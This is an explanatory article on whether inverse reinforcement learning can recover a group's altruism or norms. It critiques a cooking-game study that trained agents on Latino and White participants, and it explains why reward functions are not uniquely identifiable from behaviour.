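# Whether inverse reinforcement learning recovers a group's norms, and how fidelity is measured

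## What does inverse reinforcement learning do, and what counts as a group's norm?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what someone was trying to achieve from a record of what they did. The result is a reward function, which gives high numbers to situations or actions the person seems to seek and low numbers to those they seem to avoid. Engineers first wanted such methods for teaching machines to drive or handle objects by example. More recently, researchers have applied them to groups of people, hoping a machine could learn a community's habits of generosity by watching. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Culturally-attuned AI* with two groups of Americans playing a cooking game. Whether the learned reward matches the group's altruism or norms, and how anyone could check, depends on what the method computes and on what we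 mean by a group's norm.

### A cook with an onion

In a simplified version of that game, two cooks work in a divided kitchen, and each earns points only for their own soup. One stands close to the onions, while the other has to walk far to reach them. The closer cook has just picked up an onion and can either drop it in their own pot or leave it on a shared counter for the other cook.

Researchers model a problem like this as a Markov decision process. A state describes the kitchen at one moment, including where the cooks stand, who holds an onion and what is in the pots. An action is something the cook can do in that state. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, and the reward function gives the cook's payoff. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "with an onion in hand and the other cook empty-handed, share one time in five".

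In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies the reward, and the program looks for the policy that accumulates the most of it. In IRL, the investigator does not know the reward and tries to infer it from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. The investigator usually does know the rules of the kitchen.

Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem for optimal behaviour in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. There are many, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good. To choose among them, they used a heuristic that selects the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

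The assumption of optimality fits badly with a group that shares one onion in five, though it is reasonable for a cook who always does the same thing. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and economists' models of choice, Rawat and Rust (2026) point out that the best policy almost always picks a single action in each state. A perfect maximiser would mix sharing and keeping only if the two were worth exactly the same.

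Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed only that the expert tries to maximise a reward, not that the expert succeeds. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state, such as whether there is an onion on the counter or in the agent's own pot. They summarised a policy by its feature expectations, the total of each feature it accumulates on average, with later moments counting for less. Their algorithm alternates between finding the weights on which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin and computing the best policy for those weights. It stops once the margin is tiny.

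This works because the reward is linear in the features. If w is the vector of true weights, μ_E the expert's feature expectations and μ the learner's, then the expert's and learner's expected rewards differ by w·μ_E − w·μ, which is small whenever μ is close to μ_E, whatever w is. So the learner performs about as well as the expert under the expert's own reward function. The guarantee does not cover the weights themselves, and Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly".

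Their driving experiment gives an example of this. One of the two drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of several styles. For the style "hit as many other cars as possible", the learned weight on collisions was positive, as expected, at 0.23. For "stay in the middle lane and ignore everyone", it was also positive, at 0.009, compared with 0.81 for being in the middle lane. Taken at face value, the 0.009 means the driver slightly preferred to collide with other cars, when the demonstrator had only been ignoring them. The learned driving still resembled the demonstration.

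### The maximum entropy loop

Matching feature totals leaves a second gap, because many patterns of behaviour have the same totals. A kitchen where every cook shares a random fifth of their onions and a kitchen where one cook in five always shares look identical on average. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved the ambiguity by choosing, among all the distributions over paths that match the totals, the one with the greatest entropy. Roughly, this is the distribution that builds in no preference beyond what the data require. It has a simple form:

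P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z

Here f(path) is the feature totals along a path, θ is the vector of reward weights, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. This holds exactly when the outcomes of actions are not random. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation. A later related method, maximum causal entropy IRL, had become the most popular formulation of IRL by 2022 (Gleave and Toyer, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

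Inverse reinforcement learning finds the reward's weights in a loop. Suppose the cooks in a group put a fifth of their onions on the counter, and the reward has one adjustable weight, θ, which is the value of an onion on the counter relative to one in the cook's own pot.

The program starts from a guess, say θ = 0, and computes the policy that follows from it. Both options are worth the same under this guess, so the simulated cook shares half the time. The program then runs the policy forward through the kitchen to find the expected visits to each state. The state "onion on the counter" should follow half of all pick-ups, but in the data it follows a fifth of them. The gradient is observed minus expected visits, 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and it gives the direction in which to move θ to make the recorded behaviour more probable. Lowering θ by 0.3 reduces predicted sharing to 43 percent, and repeating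 these steps reduces it to 37 percent. The loop ends when expected and observed visits agree, here at θ ≈ −1.39.

A real task has thousands of states, and the middle step takes most of the computation. Ziebart and colleagues worked backwards from the end of a path to get the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to count visits. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and passed the difference in visits back through the network as its error signal. Oliveira and colleagues used this version.

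Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers, whom they recorded around Pittsburgh for twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They learned one set of weights for all 25, which they called the drivers' "collective utility function". On 7,403 trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4 percent for a model that chose the fastest route. This is good evidence that the method predicts routes, but weaker evidence about what any driver cared about, because they compared the predictions only with routes and had no separate measure of the drivers' preferences.

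### The noisy-choice formula

With only two options the exponential rule becomes a formula in which altruism has its own symbol. Let b be the benefit of the onion to the other cook and c the cost to the giver. Let λ, the altruism weight, be how much the giver values the other's reward relative to their own: zero for indifference, one for equal concern, negative for spite. Giving the onion away is then worth λb − c more to the giver than keeping it, and

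P(share) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(λb − c)))

The remaining symbol, β, is the consistency parameter. At β = 0, the cook shares half the time, regardless of λb and c. When β is large, the cook nearly always shares if λb exceeds c and almost never does if λb is less than c.

With b = 2, c = 2, λ = 0.3 and β = 1, the exponent is −1.4 and the cook shares about 20 percent of the time, like the group above. A cook with no concern for the other (λ = 0) would share 12 percent of the time, and one with equal concern (λ = 1) would share 50 percent of the time. If β were 5, the cook with λ = 0.3 would almost never share.

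Economists call this rule the logit and interpret its noise differently. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people may be choosing without error, and their behaviour looks random because the observer sees only part of what they see. A low β can therefore mean that the cooks are careless or that the observer is missing information the cooks have.

When a task takes several steps, the result also depends on where the model adds noise. Suppose two routes lead to the cook's own pot and one leads to the counter, and all three carry the same reward. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third, so an indifferent cook shares a third of the time. Under a model that applies the noisy rule at each decision, first pot or counter and then which route, the same cook shares half the time. Ziebart and colleagues made this point with an example of three roads between two towns,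 as an argument for their own maximum entropy model. The difference is a problem for anyone measuring altruism, because a group that shares a third of its onions would be judged indifferent under the maximum entropy model and somewhat reluctant to share under the other.

### Why not simply copy?

Behaviour cloning is a much easier way to get a machine to share a fifth of its onions. It fits a policy directly to the recorded states and actions, without using a reward. The argument for inverse reinforcement learning is that circumstances change. Abbeel and Ng appealed to the founding idea of reinforcement learning, that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

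Suppose the shared counter is moved next to the well-placed cook, so that passing an onion reduces reward by 0.5 instead of 2. The cloned policy still shares one onion in five, or has no data to act on if the new layout contains states that nobody demonstrated. With λ = 0.3 and the other numbers unchanged, the formula now gives a sharing rate of 52 percent. The cooks care as much as before but behave quite differently, and only a model that represents their caring separately from their behaviour could have predicted the change.

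Abbeel and Ng's simulated grid worlds show a milder form of the same advantage. A program that copied the expert in states where it had seen the expert act, and acted at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations than IRL to approach the expert's performance. Economists rely on the same argument to predict the effects of policies. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where the tax on new cars had been so high and steady for so long that past data gave little evidence of what a cut would do. The economists used data from the existing tax to estimate what car owners wanted, then computed how the same people would behave under other taxes.

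All this depends on what the learned reward contains. The loop above ended with θ ≈ −1.39, a single weight on leaving an onion on the counter. That weight predicts 20 percent again in the new kitchen, because it combines the giver's trouble and the other cook's gain in one number. A reward like that only restates the observed habit. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a 2026 review of IRL in travel research, says that a reward transfers only if it has captured a stable preference, and that a model can easily pick up local opportunity or congestion instead. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write that a reward "can, in principle, transfer", but that demonstrations from one environment only partly determine it.

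### Behaviour, concern and norm

In everyday speech, a group's norm can be what its members usually do, what they care about, or what they expect of one another. These are different targets, and researchers might try to recover any of them with a learned reward.

A group's average behaviour is the easiest kind of norm to recover. If the group shares a fifth of its onions, an agent trained on it should too. The maximum entropy loop is designed to match this average, since it stops only when the simulated visits match the recorded ones. Cloning can match it too. Oliveira and colleagues claim that their agents reflect each group's "average behavior". But the average may not describe any individual, as in the kitchen where one cook in five always shares and the rest never do.

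Reproducing the sharing rate does not determine λ, the members' concern for others. With b and c still at 2, cooks with λ = 0.3 and β = 1 share about a fifth of their onions. Cooks with λ = 0 and β = 0.69 share about as many, although they care nothing for their neighbour and are only less consistent in acting on their own interests. An agent could therefore imitate either kitchen perfectly and still have the wrong λ. A group also may not have a single λ. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated agent its own weights over several values, because people may rank the same values differently.

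Theorists of norms define a social norm as a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and to think it should be followed. Knowing every cook's λ exactly would not reveal whether the kitchen has such a norm. Cooks who each care about their neighbour may share without considering what the rest of the kitchen does or approves of, while cooks with λ = 0 may share because they expect reproach if they don't. Whether they are following a norm depends on their expectations, which a record of onions changing hands does not contain. Oliveira and colleagues, who measured only behaviour, list the absence of data on beliefs and intentions among their study's limitations.

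The difference between sharing out of concern and following a norm would show if the group's membership changed. Suppose several newcomers join who never share and see nothing wrong with that. Cooks moved by concern for a badly placed neighbour have no reason to stop sharing, but those who were following a norm may well stop, because they no longer expect the others to keep to it.

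## Have agents trained on two groups' behaviour reproduced their altruism?

The main attempt to reproduce the altruism of two groups of people, rather than simulated cooks, is the cooking-game study by Oliveira and colleagues, published in *PLOS One* in December 2025. The agent that learned from the more generous group correctly put a higher value on sharing. It is harder to say how closely either agent matched its group, because the researchers do not report how often the agents gave an onion away in the kitchen where the people had played.

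### Three rounds in the kitchen

Oliveira and colleagues recruited 300 adults in the United States through online platforms between November 2021 and September 2022. Of these, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, meaning that they or their ancestors were born in Latin America. The researchers expected the Latino participants to share more, citing earlier work that described Latinos in the US as more collectivistic than Whites, meaning that they put the group's harmony and welfare ahead of personal gain. Two members of the team had also found unusual generosity among young children raised in Latino American culture, according to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Joseph, 2025).

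The game was a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a commercial video game about running a kitchen. A soup takes three onions and earns 10 points for the cook who delivers it. Participants played three 60-second rounds. In Rounds 1 and 3 they had the kitchen with the nearby onions, and in Round 2 they had the one with the long walk. The other cook was always a bot, although participants did not know this. When the bot had the long walk, it signalled for help with an exclamation mark on the shared counter each time it passed the counter empty-handed. In Round 2, participants were randomly paired with either a bot that left onions on the counter for them or one that kept every onion.

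Participants gave up little by sharing. The average participant carried about ten onions in Round 1, so giving one away meant losing roughly six seconds and a third of a soup. Most participants received two dollars for about ten minutes, and nobody's pay depended on the score. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups. A participant who did not care about the score gave up almost nothing by sharing. Some of the apparent generosity could therefore be indifference to the score, and the two groups may also have differed in how much they cared about it.

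### How much the groups differed

In Round 1, the Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered (standard deviation 0.28), and the White participants shared 0.14 (standard deviation 0.21). A gap this large would rarely arise if the two populations behaved alike (analysis of variance, F = 11.81, P < 0.001), but it is modest compared with the variation within each group. The two averages are about 0.42 standard deviations apart, and the F value implies that group membership accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in sharing, so many White participants will have shared more than many Latino ones.

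By Round 3 the gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant, though the Latino participants still tended to share more. Participants who met the helpful bot in Round 2 at least doubled their sharing in Round 3 (F = 26.89, P < 0.0001), while those who met the selfish one shared about as much as before (F = 0.61, P = 0.44). One minute of the bot's help thus increased sharing by at least as much as the difference between the two groups, a factor of 1.7. The bot's effect is also the firmer finding, because the researchers assigned the bots at random, whereas the Latino and White samples may have differed in many ways besides culture.

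The agents were trained only on data from Round 1, so they could learn only how each group's members treat a stranger in the first minute, before those members have received any help themselves. The data therefore leave out returning favours, which is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by a norm of helping.

The human figures also seem inconsistent. Participants put down 2,958 onions in Round 1, and 476 of them, or 16 percent, went to the shared counter. But someone who shares between 0.14 and 0.24 onions per three-onion soup gives away only about 4 to 7 percent of their onions. Oliveira and colleagues do not comment on the mismatch. The figures would nearly agree if 0.14 and 0.24 were proportions of onions instead of onions per soup, since the average over all 300 participants would then be about 18 percent. The mismatch may also arise because people who shared a lot and delivered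 no soup have no per-soup figure. Depending on how it is resolved, an agent that matched the participants as a whole would give away one onion in six or one in eighteen.

### Training the four agents

Oliveira and colleagues cut the Round 1 recordings into short traces. Each trace begins when a participant picks up an onion and ends when they put it down, either in their own pot or on the shared counter. The researchers removed the moments when the participant stood still, then sorted the traces in two ways, by where the onion ended up and by the participant's group, and trained one agent on each of the four sets. The all-sharing agent learned from the 476 traces that ended at the counter, and the no-sharing agent learned from the other 2,482. The Latino-trained and White-trained agents learned from all of their group's traces, so their level of sharing should fall between those of the other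 two agents. Because every onion makes a trace, quick players influenced their group's agent more than slow ones did.

The reward function was a small neural network that took in 18 numbers describing the kitchen and returned a single number, the reward. Fourteen of the inputs describe the direction the cook faces, its progress along the shortest path to the stove, and its position relative to the onions, the counter and the stove. The other four are yes-or-no values for whether there is an onion on the shared counter, whether there are onions in the pot, whether the cook is holding an onion, and whether the other cook is holding one. The researchers chose these features by hand and adjusted them based on the training results.

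None of the 18 inputs records whether the bot has just called for help, how far it has to walk or what the scores are, so this reward function cannot distinguish a group that shares when asked from a group that shares unprompted. Oliveira and colleagues also hoped that the learned reward might implicitly capture a wish to make up for the other cook's worse position. But the other cook was always worse placed in the training data, and no input describes the disadvantage, so a concern for fairness and a general liking for giving onions away would produce the same reward.

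The researchers followed the maximum entropy loop, computing the policy at each pass with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They judged the fit by the mean squared error between the states the trained agent passed through and those in the human recordings, but they do not report the errors.

Oliveira and colleagues do not report a sharing rate for the agents either, although other accounts of the work imply that there was one. A University of Washington press release says the Latino-trained agent "gave away more onions than the other agent". Joseph quotes a co-author, Andrew Meltzoff, describing the Latino-trained and all-sharing agents as "more generous" when they played the participants' game. The article contains no count of onions to support this. The supplement shows one example from each group's agent, in which the Latino-trained agent carries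 its onion to the shared counter and the White-trained agent carries its onion to its own pot.

A Latino-trained agent that always shared and a White-trained agent that never did would produce the same pair of examples, but the Latino-trained agent would badly misrepresent a group that kept most of its onions. This is a real possibility, because a perfect reward maximiser almost always makes the same choice in the same situation. Only randomness left in the policy after training would let an agent share one onion in six. Letting each agent play many one-minute rounds and comparing its onions shared per soup with the group's 0.24 or 0.14 would test this.

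### The Sharing Ratio

The measure that Oliveira and colleagues do report is the Sharing Ratio, which they compute from the learned reward function:

Sharing Ratio = (average reward along a sharing path) / (average reward along a cooking path)

A sharing path runs from picking up an onion to leaving it on the counter, and a cooking path runs from picking it up to dropping it in one's own pot. The researchers took both kinds of path from the participants' traces, rescaled the rewards to run from 0 to 1, and averaged them over the steps in each path. The Sharing Ratio is the sharing path's average divided by the cooking path's. For example, if a four-step sharing path has rescaled rewards of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, its average is 0.4. If a five-step cooking path averages 0.7, the ratio is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Because the ratio compares average rewards, this result doesn't mean that the agent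 shares 57 percent of its onions, nor does it establish whether the ratio is a sound measure of altruism.

The all-sharing agent had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino-trained agent, the White-trained agent and the no-sharing agent. The all-sharing and no-sharing reference agents did not score 1 and 0, because the paths to the two destinations overlap. Carrying an onion away from the onion store earns some reward on the way to either one.

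The reference agents show that the method can distinguish a cook who always shares from one who never does. This is much easier than distinguishing the two groups, both of which mostly kept their onions. If the reference agents mark the ends of the scale, the informative part of the ordering is that the Latino-trained agent ranked above the White-trained one. This would happen half the time even if the two agents differed only because of noise in the training.

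Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning can end up behaving differently depending on their random starting points, so researchers usually train each agent several times and report the spread. Oliveira and colleagues describe no repeated runs and give no interval around any Sharing Ratio, in the article or its supplement. The only error bars they describe for the agents come from a later test with money and show variation between episodes. A second pair of agents trained on the same data might have had Sharing Ratios that were closer together or in the reverse order.

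The researchers also examined the reward functions. Both groups' agents had reward functions that gave a high value to having onions in the pot, as expected in a soup-making game. As also expected, the Latino-trained agent's function gave a higher value to an onion on the shared counter and to an onion in the other cook's hands. Oliveira and colleagues present the ability to inspect these values as an advantage over large opaque networks, since a designer could check them regularly to see what an agent has learned from the people around it.

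The value of an onion on the counter is easy to interpret, because participants who shared more put more onions there. The value of an onion in the other cook's hands is harder to interpret. A trace ends when the participant puts the onion down, before the bot can pick it up, so any onion the bot holds during a trace came from its own store or was shared by the participant earlier. The feature may still reflect generosity, since a bot with a generous neighbour will more often have a shared onion to carry. But it may also reflect timing. The bot called for help when it was empty-handed, and participants who responded would have set off for the counter then, which would lower the learned value.

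### Six rearranged kitchens

Oliveira and colleagues accept that a program that copied each group's actions would also reproduce the group's average behaviour. They base their case for inverse reinforcement learning on two tests of transfer to new circumstances, but did not try a copying program on either.

For the first test, the researchers moved the cook's starting position, the onion store and the counters to make six new layouts. Taking an onion to the shared counter took fewer steps than taking it to the pot in three layouts, more in two, and about the same number in one. They applied the reward functions from the original kitchen without further training. The Latino-trained agent had the higher Sharing Ratio in every layout, and both agents had relatively high ratios in the three layouts where sharing took fewer steps.

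This shows that the learned rewards produce sensible results outside the kitchen they came from. But the seven matching comparisons add less support for a difference between the groups than their number might suggest, because the same two reward functions produced them all. If the original difference came from noise in the training, that noise carried over into every layout. The new ratios also can't be checked against human behaviour, since the participants played only in the original kitchen. People from the two groups might respond differently to a longer or shorter walk, and they might even behave alike if, for instance, almost everyone shares when it takes only a step or two.

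### Keep or Donate

The second test, a simulation called Keep or Donate, used money instead of onions. At each of 100 steps, an agent and a poorer neighbour each have to spend 1 unit of money (with probability 0.8) or 2 units (with probability 0.2), and the agent decides whether to keep its savings or donate 1 unit. The agent starts with 5 units and receives 5, 10 or 15 more every 6, 8 or 10 steps. The neighbour starts with 2 units and receives only 2 on the same paydays. On average, the agent receives 1.25 units a step and spends 1.2, so it roughly breaks even. The neighbour receives 0.25 a step and soon runs out of money unless the agent donates.

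A reward function for onions and stoves cannot be applied directly to this task, so Oliveira and colleagues matched the features by hand. They treated "other agent has onion" as "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" as "I have the resource". They kept the learned values of these two features and dropped the other 16 inputs, including the onion on the shared counter, which is the feature closest to giving. They also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. A simple learning algorithm then found the best policy for each agent over 100,000 practice episodes.

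| Agent | What it learned from | Value of the other having the resource | Value of having it oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-sharing | Traces that ended at the pot | 0 | 1 |
| White-trained | All traces from White participants | 0.08 | 1 |
| Latino-trained | All traces from Latino participants | 0.27 | 1 |
| All-sharing | Traces that ended at the counter | 1 | 1 |

The Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained agent. Both agents tended to give when they had plenty and the neighbour had nothing. The results held when the researchers doubled the episode length, and when they changed the chance of a larger expense from 20 percent to 10 or 30 percent.

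The values in the table made this outcome almost certain. An agent with ample savings loses nothing immediately by giving away 1 unit, because it still has the resource, and it gains 0.08 or 0.27 if the neighbour is broke. Its only reason not to give is the risk of running short later, and the larger value justifies more of that risk. Varying the episodes and expenses tests this arithmetic, but not the two numbers that came from people. The test shows that values learned in one problem can drive choices in another once a person has decided which features correspond. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that hand-made features can introduce bias, and they want future agents to learn general features themselves.

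With the agent's own resource fixed at 1, the value it puts on the other's resource works much like the altruism weight λ, so 0.08 and 0.27 are the study's closest equivalent to an estimate of each group's concern for others. These values differ by a factor of 3.4, while the groups' sharing differed by a factor of 1.7. The two ratios could both be right, because altruism and sharing are not proportional in models of this kind. For example, if 0.14 and 0.24 are treated as the probabilities of sharing an onion, and the benefit and cost are both 2, the noisy-choice formula gives altruism weights of 0.09 and 0.42 when the consistency parameter β is 1, a factor of 4.6. When β is 2, it gives 0.55 and 0.71, a factor of only 1.3. The order of the groups is the same in both cases, but the ratio depends on an assumption about how reliably people choose.

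The scale of the values is also uncertain. Oliveira and colleagues call them "scaled" but don't explain how they scaled them, and the exact zeros and ones for the reference agents suggest either rescaling or round numbers set by hand. We therefore can't safely conclude that Latino participants cared about the other cook three times as much as White participants did, or that participants in either group valued the other cook's soup at a definite fraction of their own.

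No people played Keep or Donate. Oliveira and colleagues list this among their limitations and propose that Latino and White participants play the donation game. If the participants do not differ as the agents did, they say, the agents are culturally misaligned. Until someone runs that experiment, the agents' donations are only a prediction about the two groups. Rajesh Rao, the senior author, told the University of Washington that he expects the approach to scale with more, and more varied, data from each culture. More cooking data would give steadier estimates of the learned values, but finding out whether concern for someone short of onions carries over to someone short of money would require data on both situations.

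### Who was in the samples

An agent trained on a sample learns everything that distinguishes the sample, including differences unrelated to culture. The most obvious one here is gender. Women made up 77.9 percent of the White participants but only 51.8 percent of the Latino participants, and men shared more than women in Round 1. In their supplement, Oliveira and colleagues estimate the gender difference at "about 10%" after adjusting for age and political orientation, and describe it as twice the effect of cultural group.

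The Latino sample would therefore have shared more even if ethnicity made no difference. How much more depends on what the 10 percent refers to, which the researchers do not explain. The proportion of men was 26 percentage points higher in the Latino sample. If men shared 0.1 more onions per soup than women, the extra men would account for about 0.03 of the 0.10 gap between the groups. If men shared 0.2 more, they would account for about 0.05. On this rough calculation, between a quarter and a half of the raw difference could come from the higher proportion of men.

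Oliveira and colleagues confirmed that the Latino participants were still significantly more generous after controlling for these characteristics, so there is good reason to believe that gender does not fully explain the human difference. But the agents had no such correction. The researchers sorted the training traces by group alone and describe no reweighting to balance men and women. The White-trained agent learned mostly from women and the Latino-trained agent from an almost even mix, which presumably explains part of the gap between their reward functions. Reweighting the traces so that each group had the same proportion of men would be a simple correction and would probably bring the two agents closer together.

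The samples differed politically too. Centrists made up 41.1 percent of the White participants and 20.9 percent of the Latino participants, who included more people on both the left and the right. In Round 3, left-leaning participants who had received help shared more than centrists who had, but Oliveira and colleagues calculate that they would need 205 people in each political group to be confident about such comparisons. The agents never learned from Round 3, so this pattern cannot have affected them.

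Group membership explains only about 4 percent of the variation in sharing. The other 96 percent comes from differences between members of the same group or from chance events within a single minute of play. An agent given only a person's group can therefore predict very little about how generous that person will be.

### Collectivism and generosity to strangers

The prediction that Latino participants would share more rested partly on their being more collectivistic, but some psychologists now dispute that collectivism implies generosity. *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course* (2026), a post by Thomas Talhelm and his co-authors for Springer Nature Research Communities, argues that researchers have confused general warmth towards people with practical duties in close relationships, and that collectivism consists of those duties.

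*Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study by Talhelm's team in *Nature Human Behaviour* that covered more than 12,000 people in 100 cultures. Across 76 earlier studies, the standard questionnaires had found the expected differences between East Asian and Western participants no more often than chance. The team therefore wrote a new scale for responsibilism, their term for binding duties to family and friends. It revealed large differences between the same regions and also matched behaviour outside the questionnaire, such as how often several generations live together.

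The cook in the other kitchen is a stranger, not family or a friend. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, the business school where Talhelm works, the older questionnaires mistakenly included, among other things, pleasant feelings about being nice to strangers. If Talhelm is right, a collectivistic upbringing gives people no particular reason to hand an onion to a stranger, so an agent that has learned to do so has not learned collectivism.

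Other findings are also evidence against equating collectivism with kindness. Talhelm had earlier described one experiment in the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Your Understanding of Collectivism Is Probably Wrong*. Participants read about situations such as an eager coworker's behaviour, and those in China were more likely than Americans to be wary of members of their own group. In an opinion article for the Star Tribune, a researcher who had compared seven forms of altruism, including charitable giving and volunteering, across 152 countries wrote that more individualistic countries were more generous.

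The dispute does not affect the difference that Oliveira and colleagues measured, since the Latino participants shared more onions whatever the reason. The prediction also had support independent of collectivism, notably the work on generosity in young children. The results that Talhelm's team emphasise compare East Asia with the West, which may be a poor guide to Latino and White Americans. But the dispute makes it risky to describe what the agents learned as a general cultural value. Someone who took the Latino-trained agent to represent a collectivistic outlook might expect it to favour relatives over strangers, but nothing in its training data concerns relatives.

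Oliveira and colleagues give an example of how an agent's lesson about generosity can be limited to the setting it was trained on. In the Trust Game, one player decides how much money to send to another, who then decides how much to return. Maasai men in East Africa played differently when the experimenter described the game in terms of a local gift-giving tradition, even though the available choices were the same. An agent trained on only one version would therefore have learned a different level of generosity from the same men than an agent trained on the other.

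## Why can the same behaviour fit different levels of altruism?

In Round 1 of the cooking game, the participants put 16 percent of their onions on the shared counter. An agent could match that rate while being spiteful, indifferent or fairly altruistic, because the rate also depends on how reliably cooks act on what they value, what they expect to happen next and what they notice. Inverse reinforcement learning makes assumptions about these three factors. If an assumption fits one group better than another, the method can assign different altruism weights to two equally generous groups.

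### One sharing rate, many altruism weights

Take the noisy-choice formula with the benefit b and the cost c both equal to 1. A sharing rate of 16 percent then requires

β(λ − 1) = ln(0.16 / 0.84) ≈ −1.66

This is one equation with two unknowns, and every row of this table satisfies it:

| Consistency β | Altruism weight λ | Description | Predicted sharing if the cost halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.66 | Spiteful and erratic | 24% |
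| 1.66 | 0 | Indifferent | 30% |
| 5 | 0.67 | Fairly altruistic and consistent | 70% |
| 20 | 0.92 | Close to equal concern, very consistent | Over 99% |

Data on a million more onions from the same kitchen would give the sharing rate to several decimal places but would not rule out any of the rows. However, because the group shares less than half the time, λ must be below 1 for any positive β.

Recordings from a kitchen where sharing costs half as much would easily separate the rows if β stayed the same, but Oliveira and colleagues trained their agents only on Round 1, where the cost hardly varied. A cook's route to the pot also gives some evidence about β, since an erratic cook wanders and hesitates, but they removed the moments when participants stood still.

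Two groups can appear to differ in altruism when they differ only in β. If the groups' figures of 0.24 and 0.14 are again treated as sharing probabilities, and everyone in both groups has λ = 0.5, a β of 2.3 in the first group and 3.6 in the second accounts for the whole gap. An analyst who assumed a β of 2.3 for both would estimate λ at 0.5 for the first group and 0.21 for the second, and would wrongly conclude that the second group is less altruistic.

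Differences in skill, attention or familiarity with video games could all produce a gap in β of this size. Noise pulls the sharing rate towards one half, so when both groups keep most of their onions, the less practised or more distracted group looks more generous. Nothing in the study suggests that the Latino and White participants differed in this way, but the learned rewards would look much the same if they did. The problem extends beyond this study. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) identify altruism by observing simulated agents with different partners, but they assume in their proofs that all the agents share one known β.

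### Rewards that leave behaviour unchanged

Knowing β would not be enough, because different reward functions can produce the same policy. Ng, Harada and Russell described the best-known case, potential shaping, in 1999. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each situation, and change the reward R for moving from situation s to situation s′ by action a as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

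A reward is multiplied by the discount factor γ for each step it lies in the future. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 1 while a shared onion lies on the counter and 0 otherwise. Putting an onion there earns an extra 0.9. If the other cook takes it on the next step, that step loses 1, which is discounted to 0.9, so the two changes cancel. The same happens along any path, since the formula adds each later situation's Φ once and subtracts it once. Only −Φ for the starting situation remains, and it is the same whatever the cook does. The best policy therefore stays the best, and a noisy cook's choices do not change either.

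Anyone who looked only at the step onto the counter would conclude that the second reward function belongs to a more generous cook. The Sharing Ratio would count the bonus but miss the later penalty, because a sharing path ends at the counter. Oliveira and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their network takes only the current situation as input, not the action or the next situation, which rules out most potentials. But a reward for something the cook cannot influence also leaves behaviour unchanged, and the cook has almost no influence over whether the bot is already holding an onion. If the training episodes ended where the traces do, before the bot can take the participant's onion, the participants' choices contained little direct evidence about the value of an onion in the other cook's hands, which is the value the researchers carried over to Keep or Donate.

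Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that fits a given noisy policy. With π(a|s) for the probability of action a in situation s, and β for consistency as before, these rewards are

r(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where v(s) is the total value the cook expects from situation s onwards, and E[v(s′)] is its average over the situations that may follow. Any v will do. In a kitchen with 1,000 situations and six actions, a reward function has 6,000 numbers. The policy fixes 5,000 of them, because the six probabilities in each situation must add up to one, and leaves the other 1,000 free.

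Behaviour depends on the sum of an action's immediate reward and the value of what it leads to later, so it doesn't reveal how much each contributes. A cook who enjoys giving may act identically to one who gives in the hope of getting an onion in return. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward can be determined up to a constant by observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. Their proof assumes exact knowledge of both policies. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

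*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares what different kinds of data leave undetermined, even in unlimited quantity. Noisy behaviour is more informative than perfectly consistent behaviour. If a cook never shares, we learn only that λb is less than c, but if the cook sometimes shares, the rate shows how close λb is to c. Even noisy choices don't reveal potential shaping, or a shift of reward between an action's possible outcomes that keeps their average the same.

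Suppose the other cook collects half the onions left on the counter. One giver values a collected onion at 2 and an ignored one at 0. Another values putting an onion out at 1, whatever happens to it. Both expect a value of 1 from sharing an onion, so they share equally often, though only the first cares whether anyone benefits. If the other cook starts collecting every onion, sharing becomes worth 2 to the first giver but is still worth 1 to the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that when rewards depend on the next situation, an action's learned reward can have any average value in a new environment where the action's outcomes have different probabilities.

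### More kitchens, fewer possible rewards

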